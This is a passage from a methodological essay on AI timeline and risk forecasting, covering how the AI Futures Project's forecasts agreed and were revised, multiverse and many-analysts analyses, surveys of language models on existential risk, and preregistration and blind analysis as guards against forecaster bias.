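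Even so, the speed-up is a better indicator than the time horizon in one respect. People can reason about what it means for AI to make programmers 20 times faster, and the requirements of 20 and 32 lead to dates only four months apart. The time-horizon requirements in the 2025 forecast differed by a factor of 80.

### Agreement between the three methods

All three indicators gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became somewhat more confident in the forecast. Comparing events with the *AI 2027* story also gave a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had started making that comparison in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

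The raw data from METR's tests, surveys of programmers and company accounts are largely separate, and each source can be wrong for different reasons. A badly designed coding task, for example, has no effect on Anthropic's revenue. If the three had implied dates decades apart, the forecasters would have learned that at least one was misleading, so the agreement is some evidence.

But each method also needs a guess about what level corresponds to Automated Coder, and the same few people made all three guesses. For revenue, the forecasters estimated how much the leading company would earn at that point. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is near the middle of their range, a target ten times as high delays the date by 15 months. Someone who already expects Automated Coder in 2028 will tend to find targets that imply 2028 more reasonable, even without calculating the result. The forecasters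 acknowledged this risk and mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs.

The full versions of the methods also shared a model of how computing power and research turn into better AI. If that model overestimated the supply of chips, for example, all three dates would be too early.

Suppose the date from each of the three methods has a standard error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of 2/√3, or 1.2 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average is 2 × √((1 + 2*ρ*)/3). At a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost nothing to the first. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the shared guesses and the shared model make a high value more likely than a low one.

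A better clue is that Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and measurements in April, yet their medians were two years apart. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The forecasts depended heavily on who made them and only slightly on the method. To test whether the methods support one another, the AI Futures Project could ask a different group to choose the inputs for each method, without telling any group what the others had found.

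### The November 2026 revision

The agreement lasted less than three months. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is a harder milestone than Automated Coder, because the AI has to replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

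Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

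They responded with several new extrapolations. A straight line through the recent rate of progress in choosing good experiments gave a date between July and the end of 2027, depending on the version. Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and the speed-up that employees reported gave mid-2028. The forecasters also took their August model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. These gave a median of February 2027, but such simulations were very unlikely under the model. An observation that surprising is also a reason to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

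The new dates are close to those of the original 2025 forecast, which had a superhuman coder arriving in early 2027 under superexponential growth. The old calculation still had errors, and correcting them moved the date years later. Improving a model can therefore move its forecast away from the date that later evidence supports.

The new evidence also depends on analytic choices. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With 80% of the increase attributed to AI, the wider range implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.1 to 2.5. At the low end, AI would barely be accelerating progress, and much of the reason for the November revision would disappear. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR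 found most informative.

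## Running every reasonable version of an estimate

An analyst with several defensible ways to calculate a number can run every reasonable combination of analytic choices and report all the results, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on those choices. This is called multiverse analysis. Psychologists developed it for experiments, but anyone with a formula and a list of possible inputs can do the same for a forecast.

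### How the method works

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to a 2013 study of 275 women, the one mentioned earlier that compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25. That study reported that single women were less religious at peak fertility, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

Steegen and colleagues first listed the choices involved in preparing the women's answers for analysis. Where possible, they took the alternatives for each choice from other papers by the same research group.

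| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

This makes 180 combinations, of which they dropped 60 as inconsistent. They then repeated the published test on each of the remaining 120 datasets. The result was significant in 7 of them, or 6%, close to the 5% expected if fertility had no effect. In the original team's second study, of 502 women, the result was significant more often, in 88 of 210 combinations.

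The last step is to find out which choices matter. In the second study, the result depended heavily on how to classify women who said they were dating or involved with one partner. When Steegen and colleagues counted them as being in a relationship, the effect mostly disappeared. A clearer question about relationships would have removed this choice and cut the first study's combinations from 120 to 40. Steegen and colleagues call removing choices in this way "deflating the multiverse", and consider it the proper response to a result that depends on arbitrary choices.

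In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method that adds a significance test. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. Their main example was the claim, from a 2014 paper, that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Four critiques followed, each in favor of a different analysis.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five main decisions, including how to measure the femininity of a name and which storms to leave out. The original researchers had dropped the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, after running the analysis with both included, according to the supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020). Combining the reasonable options gave 1,728 specifications.

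The specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each one. For the hurricanes, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 extra deaths. Only 37 of the 1,728 estimates that Simonsohn and colleagues calculated were statistically significant.

To test the whole curve at once, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, so that any link between names and deaths was accidental, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500, at least as many specifications were significant as in the real data (37), which gives a p-value of 0.85. The real data therefore look much like data in which names make no difference.

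A forecaster can list the choices and graph the results, but has no equivalent of the shuffling test. Simonsohn and colleagues knew what the curve should look like if names didn't matter. A forecast of AGI by 2036 has no such baseline, so a multiverse analysis can show how much the answer varies but not whether any of the answers is right.

### Many teams, one dataset

In a multiverse analysis, one team guesses what other analysts might reasonably have done. Some researchers have instead recruited the other analysts.

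Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and the referees they had met, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89, which is slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, which is nearly triple the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The differences weren't readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work.

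In the immigration experiment discussed earlier, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to explain such differences by recording every decision. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* lists 107 decisions that at least three teams made, from the choice of survey question to the statistical software. About a quarter of the 1,253 estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The recorded decisions explained 2.6% of the total variance, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained.

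This is compatible with the later finding by Borjas and Breznau that five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the average results of pro- and anti-immigration teams. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that the gap is real, but even if it is, it is a small part of the total variation. Borjas and Breznau's main models, which include the researchers' disciplines and experience, explain only 6% to 7% of the variance in the estimates.

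Some of the spread in both experiments probably came from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, covering subjects from pensions to housing. Immigration could affect support for one of these policies and not another. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, make a similar criticism of the red-card study, whose teams interpreted the research question differently. AI forecasts have the same problem when forecasters define AGI differently.

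The organisers of these experiments also chose questions that leave analysts a lot of freedom, so the results may be worse than usual. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse a claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The size of the effect was less stable, with only about a third of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original figure. Experiments held up better than observational studies, and analysts who rated their own expertise highly were no closer to the original results than the rest.

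Forecasts of AI risk are probably less stable than the results of most of these studies, because forecasters don't share a dataset and nobody can run an experiment. The many-teams results suggest that a multiverse built by one analyst will understate how much real analysts differ. When Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 versions of the immigration analysis themselves, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. The researchers could explain far less of the variance among the real teams, who had made many small decisions that nobody thought to list.

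### Ten versions of AGI by 2036

Davidson's prior for the arrival of AGI is easy to run as a small multiverse because the one-line formula given earlier produces each answer. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, for five first-trial probabilities and two start years. Davidson thought a first-trial probability outside the range from 1/3000 to 1/50 would be hard to justify.

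| First-trial probability | Start year 1956 | Start year 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 18.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.48% | 1.55% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 0.53% |

The highest result is 36 times the lowest. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, the choice of first-trial probability accounts for 99% of the variance in the results, and the choice of start year accounts for about half a percent. The small remainder arises because the start year matters more when the first-trial probability is high. When the results are measured in percentage points instead, the first-trial probability still accounts for 93% of the variance.

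Two forecasters at opposite ends of this table therefore disagree about how hard AGI should have looked at the start, and have little reason to argue about whether serious AI research began in 1956 or 2000. They can't settle their disagreement from the grid, which contains no information about that difficulty beyond the five values chosen as inputs, but they can use it to see what kind of evidence would help. The first-trial probability comes largely from a list of successful research projects, so a historian who counted the projects that failed could rule out some of the rows. That would deflate this multiverse, just as a better questionnaire would have deflated the fertility study's.

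The grid leaves out other choices, notably the definition of a trial. Davidson published results for low, central and high first-trial probabilities under each of three definitions. Across those nine results, the first-trial probability still accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance in the logarithms, and the definition of a trial accounts for most of the rest. Davidson had already identified the first-trial probability as the most important input in his sensitivity analysis, and he published a tool that lets readers try other inputs.

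Some disputes involve more than one choice. In the simpler model behind *AI 2027*, without the acceleration from AI research, combining two growth curves with two required task lengths gave four estimates of the wait for a superhuman coder, ranging from 29 to 73 months. The choice of curve accounts for about 61% of the variance in these estimates, the required task length for 29%, and their interaction for 9%. They interact because the task length matters much more on the exponential curve, which an analyst who changed one input at a time could miss.

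### Deciding which versions count

In 2021, the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad raised the main objection to multiverse analysis, which is that it treats the options as interchangeable when some are often better than others. Including poor options alongside good ones widens the spread of results and can hide a sound finding among badly justified alternatives. A reader may then conclude that the data show nothing, even though the best analyses agree.

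In the grid for AGI, one bad option can easily exaggerate the disagreement and misidentify its main source. Suppose an analyst adds a start year of 5000 BC and counts every ancient year as much as a modern one, which Davidson rejected. The five new results are all about 0.2%, and the ratio of the highest result to the lowest grows from 36 to 118. The start year now accounts for 64% of the variance in the logarithms of the results, and the first-trial probability for only 26%.

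Listing too many similar options can make the results misleading, even if each option is reasonable. Adding first-trial probabilities of 1/60 and 1/75 to the original grid doesn't widen the range, because both lie between 1/50 and 1/100. But it adds four results to the upper end of the table, which raises the average of the cells.

| Versions included | Range | Ordinary average | Median | Geometric mean |
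|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 0.5% to 19% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Also a start in 5000 BC | 0.2% to 19% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Also 1/60 and 1/75 | 0.5% to 19% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 5.1% |

Someone who wanted a particular number could thus shop for a multiverse instead of a reference class. The averages in the table range from 1.4% to 9.7%, even though each comes from the same formula and from an analyst who reported every version.

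Steegen and colleagues accept that listing the options is subjective and that some may be better than others, but they argue that reporting a single combination is much more misleading. They add that when one option is clearly the best, the results from the others are uninformative. By that standard the 5000 BC column doesn't belong in the grid, but the method can't establish this, so someone has to make the argument about ancient years.

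Simonsohn and colleagues also think that only an expert can draw up the list, and that different experts will draw up different lists. They value the method because it separates two kinds of disagreement. Analysts may accept roughly the same set of specifications but report different ones. Publishing the full set then removes most of the dispute. If they accept different sets, they have to argue about theory.

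In the AGI grid, a forecaster who accepts only 1/50 and 1/100 gets between 9% and 19%, while one who accepts only 1/1000 and 1/3000 gets between 0.5% and 1.6%. These ranges don't overlap, so both forecasters could publish every estimate they consider reasonable and still disagree by at least a factor of five. If both accept all five values but one reports 12% and the other 0.5%, they don't really disagree, and publishing the full grid would show that.

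The objection is therefore a good reason to justify each option, but not to go back to reporting only one. If an analyst publishes a grid that includes a weak option, critics can at least see it and exclude the results that depend on it, which they can't do with a single headline figure.

### Choosing an average

Most people who use a forecast need a single number, and a multiverse doesn't provide one. The three averages in the table measure slightly different things.

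Someone who thinks that exactly one version is correct, and that each is equally likely, should start with the ordinary average, which is 6.5% for the original grid. But they should then adjust the weights, because some versions fit the past better than others. With a start in 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/50 implies only a 43% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, while 1/3000 implies a 98% chance. Applying Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the versions that gave a higher chance of no AGI by then, which lowers the average from 6.5% to 5.6%. Davidson made the same kind of correction in his overall estimate.

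The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest results are. This protects it from a single absurd version, but also discards real information. If the top result in the grid rose from 19% to 90%, the median would stay at 4.5%, even though a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 90% should worry anyone planning for AGI.

The geometric mean suits estimates of the same quantity that tend to be wrong by some factor, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A single answer of 0% makes the whole average 0%, which is awkward for risk estimates. An analyst can replace zeros with a small number, but then has to choose the number. If one person in ten answers 0%, changing the replacement from 0.1% to 0.0001% halves the average.

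Choosing weights raises the same difficulty more openly, because an analyst can get any answer between 0.5% and 19% by shifting weight among the ten cells. The ordinary average is 5.3% if the five first-trial probabilities get weights of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, to reflect Davidson's preference for the middle of the range, and 1956 gets 85% of the weight, as it did in Davidson's central estimate. That is close to the unweighted figure, so a moderate preference for the middle makes little difference here. But a forecaster who is confident in either end of the range will get a very different result, and will still need to justify that confidence.

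The averaging rule matters more when the estimates differ widely. For the ten cells, the highest average is less than twice the lowest. For the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's premises, whose estimates covered a much wider range, the ordinary average was about nine times the geometric mean. An analyst should therefore name the averaging rule before calculating anything, or report all three averages.

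### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If all versions of an estimate agree, the choice among them doesn't matter for the headline number. But like the three methods for forecasting Automated Coder, they may agree partly because they share data or assumptions.

In the hurricane analysis, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates pointed towards more deaths from storms with feminine names. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the specifications used nearly the same storms, so an accidental pattern in the data would push most of them in one direction. When Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names, agreement at least that strong turned up about 16% of the time.

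*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides a much larger case of agreement, this time about AI risk. Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

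| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary average | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

Whether the language models or the researchers gave the higher risk estimate depends on whether we compare medians or means. The models' median is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is more than a third lower than the researchers' mean. The models' median and mean are almost identical because their answers are so close together.

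The models' answers are this close together partly because each model's five answers were averaged, which smooths out some of the variation, while each researcher answered once. Based on Kauk's figures for the models' run-to-run consistency, single answers would probably have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'.

Companies train language models on overlapping text, including expert surveys, news stories about those surveys and years of argument over p(doom). About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the training developers use to make models behave as they want.

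Averaging 241 answers improves accuracy much less when their errors are correlated. If every pair of *n* estimates has errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about ten independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1 and two if it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding another thousand models would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

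Correlation also makes the answers look more precise than they are. The spread among the models reflects only the part of their errors that they don't share. If the correlation is 0.9, a spread of 4.6 points implies that each model's typical error is about 14.5 points, because most of the error is shared and shifts all the answers together. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it can't be determined from the answers alone.

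Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Price is a rough guide to ability, so more capable models may estimate the risk more accurately. But newer models may agree because their developers use more of the same texts and similar training methods, and more expensive models might differ in which human opinions they reproduce. The survey data can't show which of these explanations is right.

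Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If these models still gave estimates near 10%, copying a published number would no longer explain their agreement. They would still have learned from the same human arguments about AI, so the result would be better evidence of what those arguments imply than of whether they are correct.

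## Fixing the choices before seeing the answer

Someone who runs a multiverse analysis still has to choose which options to include and how to weight them, and can often see which choices raise or lower the result. To guard against being swayed by the result, researchers in several fields fix their choices before they see it. They developed their methods for experiments and building projects, but AI forecasters can borrow parts of them.

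### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, a researcher posts the hypothesis and the planned analysis in a public archive before seeing the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published paper. If the psychologists who studied fertility and red clothing had preregistered days 6 to 14 as peak fertility, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the data influenced that choice.

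A researcher who preregisters can still leave a disappointing study unpublished. Registered reports address this with two stages of review, which Chambers and Tzavella (2022) describe in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*. Before the study begins, reviewers assess the question and the method. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Once the study is finished, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the data justify their conclusions, but they can no longer object to the method.

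*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported 96% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers and 44% in the registered reports.

Selective reporting probably explains much of that gap, but Chambers and Tzavella note two other possible contributors: authors who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found less support for hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching makes the two groups more alike, but it can't show that their hypotheses were equally risky.

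The size of the gap varies a great deal between comparisons.

| Comparison | Hypotheses supported, preregistered | Hypotheses supported, ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports (first hypothesis) | 44% | 96% |
| Sport science, registered reports (first hypothesis) | 70% | 86% |
| Parapsychology, registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |
| Psychology, registries that mostly don't review plans | About 68% | About 68% |

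The sport science figures come from *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* by Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found only ten registered reports to include. The other two rows come from *Study preregistration* by Wiseman and Watt (2026), who compared studies of alleged psychic powers and cited an earlier team's comparison of preregistered and ordinary psychology papers.

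Parapsychology makes a good test because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, about 5% of well-run tests should succeed by chance, so the 47% success rate in ordinary papers suggests that something is wrong with them. Preregistration removed most of the excess. The parapsychology registry's administrators asked for revisions to nearly every plan, and researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce bias only with this much scrutiny. The table fits that explanation, but its comparisons also differ in subject and in how the researchers chose the papers.

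### Vague plans and broken ones

A plan restricts a researcher only if it is specific. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020), pairs of coders counted the hypotheses in 106 psychology plans and agreed on the number only 14% of the time. Researchers who filled in a detailed 26-question form left themselves less freedom than those who used a short form, but neither form removed all of it.

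Researchers also depart from their plans, often without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that their authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

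Some departures from a preregistered plan are harmless. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake and disclosed it. But *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found frequent undisclosed departures across 300 studies. In medicine, where registration is standard for clinical trials, *Discrepancy review* cites an estimate that 29% to 37% of registered studies differ from their registration on a primary outcome, the main result the study set out to measure.

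A forecaster could easily write a plan that is just as loose. A plan to "use the record of past technologies" would allow both the set of ten feared technologies that gave an 8% risk of extinction and the set of a hundred that gave 1%.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, someone hides or alters the data so that the analysts can't see the result until they have settled on a method. They can still revise the method before then, which a strict preregistered plan doesn't allow. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends the practice to psychologists, notes that it takes at least two parties, one to blind the data and another to design the analysis.

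Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, used an elaborate version to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had found a value about 3.5 standard deviations from the theoretical prediction, which hinted at unknown particles, so everyone knew which results would be exciting. The measurement depends on how fast the muon's spin turns in a magnetic field, so the physicists hid the speed of the clock that timed it.

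The clock normally runs at 40 megahertz. The collaboration moved it to an undisclosed setting between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). That range is 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the uncertainty in the final result, so nobody could guess the true value from the blinded one. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the real frequency (*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*, 2022).

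Five teams analysed the data, each with a further hidden offset in its software so that no team could adjust its analysis to match another's answer. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), which covers the first round of data, explains that each team chose a phrase and a program turned it into a secret number. After finishing their checks, the teams switched to a common offset and compared results. They removed that offset and learned the clock's true speed only after deciding to publish.

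Hiding the answer can change the result of even a simple measurement. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes an experimenter who measured a type of nerve connection in normal mice and in mice with a mutation that causes motor neurone disease. The experimenter found no significant difference when they didn't know which mice were which, but found that the connections were about 20% smaller in the mutant mice when they did. This was one person's work, but they didn't know anyone was studying the effect of blinding.

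Few researchers outside physics work this way. Of the 515 studies covered by *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, 5% mentioned a preregistration and none reported a blind analysis. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, but they acknowledge the obvious obstacle that it makes it harder for researchers to get the results they hope for.

### Reference classes fixed by rule

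Governments have gone further with building projects by taking the choice of reference class away from the forecaster. In June 2004 the British Department for Transport published guidance by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. The guidance sorts transport projects into classes and uses past overruns to set the percentage that planners must add to their cost estimate for each class. The percentage is higher when planners will accept less risk of an overrun.

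The first test came that October, when consultants at Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed the plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, with £256 million for the work and £64 million in reserve. The guidance called for a 40% reserve to give an even chance of staying within budget and 57% to give an 80% chance.

| Edinburgh tram | Cost in 2004 prices |
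|---|---|
| Promoters' estimate | £320 million |
| Even chance of staying within budget | £357 million |
| 80% chance of staying within budget | £400 million |
| Final cost | £628 million |

The line opened in 2014, three years late. Even the more cautious of the two adjusted figures covered only about a quarter of the gap between the first estimate and the final cost, though the comparison is rough because the route changed after 2004. One bad overrun doesn't refute the method, since a fifth of projects should exceed an 80% limit. The reviewers had also warned that their figures were probably too low, because the percentages apply to projects when the decision to build is made, and this one hadn't reached that stage.

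The rule moved the estimate in the right direction, and the promoters couldn't avoid it by arguing that their tram was more like some cheaper project. This was possible because Flyvbjerg knew the costs of many finished projects and had no stake in this one. An official writing a similar rule for AI catastrophe would have no finished cases to draw on and would probably already have an opinion about the answer.

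### How far AI forecasters have done this

Many AI forecasters publish dated predictions. These let others check the answer later but don't restrict how the forecaster arrives at it, so they aren't preregistration, though people sometimes mistake them for it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, fixed the wording and deadline of every question but let participants use any method or none at all.

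In their August 2026 update, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they set their model's inputs. They tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, but disclosed that Eli Lifland had seen the results from the simple version of the speed-up model before he set his own inputs for that method.

Fixing the inputs first stops a forecaster from changing one, watching the date move and changing it again. It does less to stop forecasters from steering the result with what they already know. Daniel Kokotajlo reported that he guessed the inputs without doing the arithmetic in his head, but anyone who has worked on timelines for years knows that a longer doubling time means a later date. His inputs to the simple model gave almost the same date as his April forecast. He may have been right all along,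 or his expectations may have shaped the inputs, and nobody can tell which from the published figures.

The forecasters also hadn't fully fixed what they were predicting. Their supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. In August they settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, a forecaster whose date passed without the predicted event could have chosen whether to blame a slowdown, using whichever reading was more convenient.

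Readers get better protection from another part of the update, where each forecaster published the model's output next to a personal adjustment. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. Readers outside the project can't verify that a forecaster avoided looking at results, but they can see a ten-point adjustment and judge the reasons for it.

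### Objections

Forecasters already know roughly what most reference classes will yield, so they can't hide the answer from themselves as physicists can by hiding the speed of a clock. A written plan helps more when the count is still unknown. For example, nobody has counted the failed projects missing from Davidson's list of ambitious research successes, so people who wrote down today what qualifies as a serious project couldn't be sure what estimate their definition would produce.

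For a complicated model, a colleague could add the same secret number of months to every date the model produces. The forecasters could still see how each input changes the output and look for errors, without knowing the real dates. This wouldn't work for the simple speed-up model, because anyone can redo the calculation by hand.

Another difficulty is that AGI will arrive at most once, whereas a psychologist can test a plan on new participants. Researchers who work with existing records face a milder version of this problem. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* suggests that an independent "data guardian" shuffle the records, which breaks the links between variables but leaves the distribution of each one intact. The researcher tests the analysis on the shuffled data and then preregisters it. Shuffling wouldn't hide a base rate, though, because the share of projects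 that failed stays the same in any order. The guardian would have to withhold the number of failures.

AI forecasters receive new evidence and can decide in advance how they will respond to it. The AI Futures forecasters devised the new extrapolations in their November 2026 update after seeing METR's assessment of Anthropic. If they had recorded in August which measurement would make them abandon the model, and what they would use instead, readers could tell how much of the November revision the evidence required. Such a commitment helps with timelines but much less with the probability of extinction, since few measurements bear on that directly.

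Critics of preregistration also point out that committing to a bad method doesn't improve it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and that departing from the plan may make their conclusions more valid. For example, a binding plan would have preserved the errors in the AI Futures Project's first model.

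This is a strong argument against treating a plan as binding, but a weaker one against writing it down. The blog post *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* describes preregistration as "a floor, not a ceiling", a list of things the researcher will do before doing anything else that seems useful. Blinding also lets researchers correct a plan before the result can influence them. In the experiment reported in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the analyst found an inconsistency in the preregistered plan and corrected it while the data were still blinded. A forecaster who discovers an error only after seeing the answer can publish the estimate both with and without the correction.

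Finally, AI changes quickly, and a forecaster tied to an old plan may learn too slowly. Chambers and Tzavella list how long the first round of review takes among the drawbacks of registered reports, and a forecast that waited months for approval might be out of date before anyone calculated it. But the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, and writing a page of commitments that expires at the next update would not delay them. The forecasters would sometimes have to label a good new idea as unplanned until then, which seems a minor drawback.

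### A protocol tried on one forecast

These methods can be combined into a procedure for a single estimate:

1. Fix the outcome, along with any deadline and assumptions, and promise to publish whatever number results.
2. Ask people with opposed views to list the reference classes or other evidence to use, with a rule for what belongs in each.
3. Set the weights and the method of averaging.
4. Have someone else apply the rules and count the cases.
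5. Show the result to everyone at the same time.
6. Report every departure from the plan and how much it changed the answer.

The red-card study is a precedent for judging methods before results. The organisers sent the 29 teams' methods to all the researchers, without names or results. The researchers rated one another's approaches and could then revise their own (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015).

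Kokotajlo's speed-up forecast is simple enough to work through by hand. This is only a practice run because the figures are already public, so it can't show what people would have chosen without knowing them. The outcome is the number of months from August 2026 until Automated Coder arrives, if nobody deliberately slows development. To keep the example short, the protocol sets only the current speed-up, the most influential input. The other two inputs stay at Kokotajlo's values, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20.

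Someone who expects Automated Coder soon might propose a rule that selects surveys of staff at leading AI companies, because those staff use the strongest models. A sceptic might propose one that selects studies measuring programmers' work, because people can misjudge their own speed. Among the evidence the AI Futures Project cited, the first rule selects the April survey at Anthropic, which gave a speed-up of 4, and the second selects METR's study, which gave 1.04 to 1.2 (midpoint 1.12).

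| Weights and averaging method | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Equal weights, averaging the speed-ups | 18 months | February 2028 |
| Three-quarters on the survey, averaging the waits | 19 months | March 2028 |
| Equal weights, averaging the waits | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Three-quarters on the study, averaging the waits | 31 months | March 2029 |
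| Study only | 37 months | September 2029 |

The two sides begin two years apart. Even if they agree on equal weights, averaging the speed-ups and averaging the waits give dates seven months apart. Unless the plan specifies which to average, whoever does the arithmetic can choose a date in early or late 2028 and truthfully say that both sides had equal weight.

The rehearsal also shows one way the participants might depart from their plan. Kokotajlo drew on a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was speeding up research work by a factor of 1.7. That estimate covers more than coding and fits neither rule. Suppose the participants had agreed to average the waits with equal weights, and after seeing the result someone argued for including Greenblatt's figure as a third source. The average would change by less than half a month, so once the participants reported that, readers would have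 no reason to care whether the figure was included.

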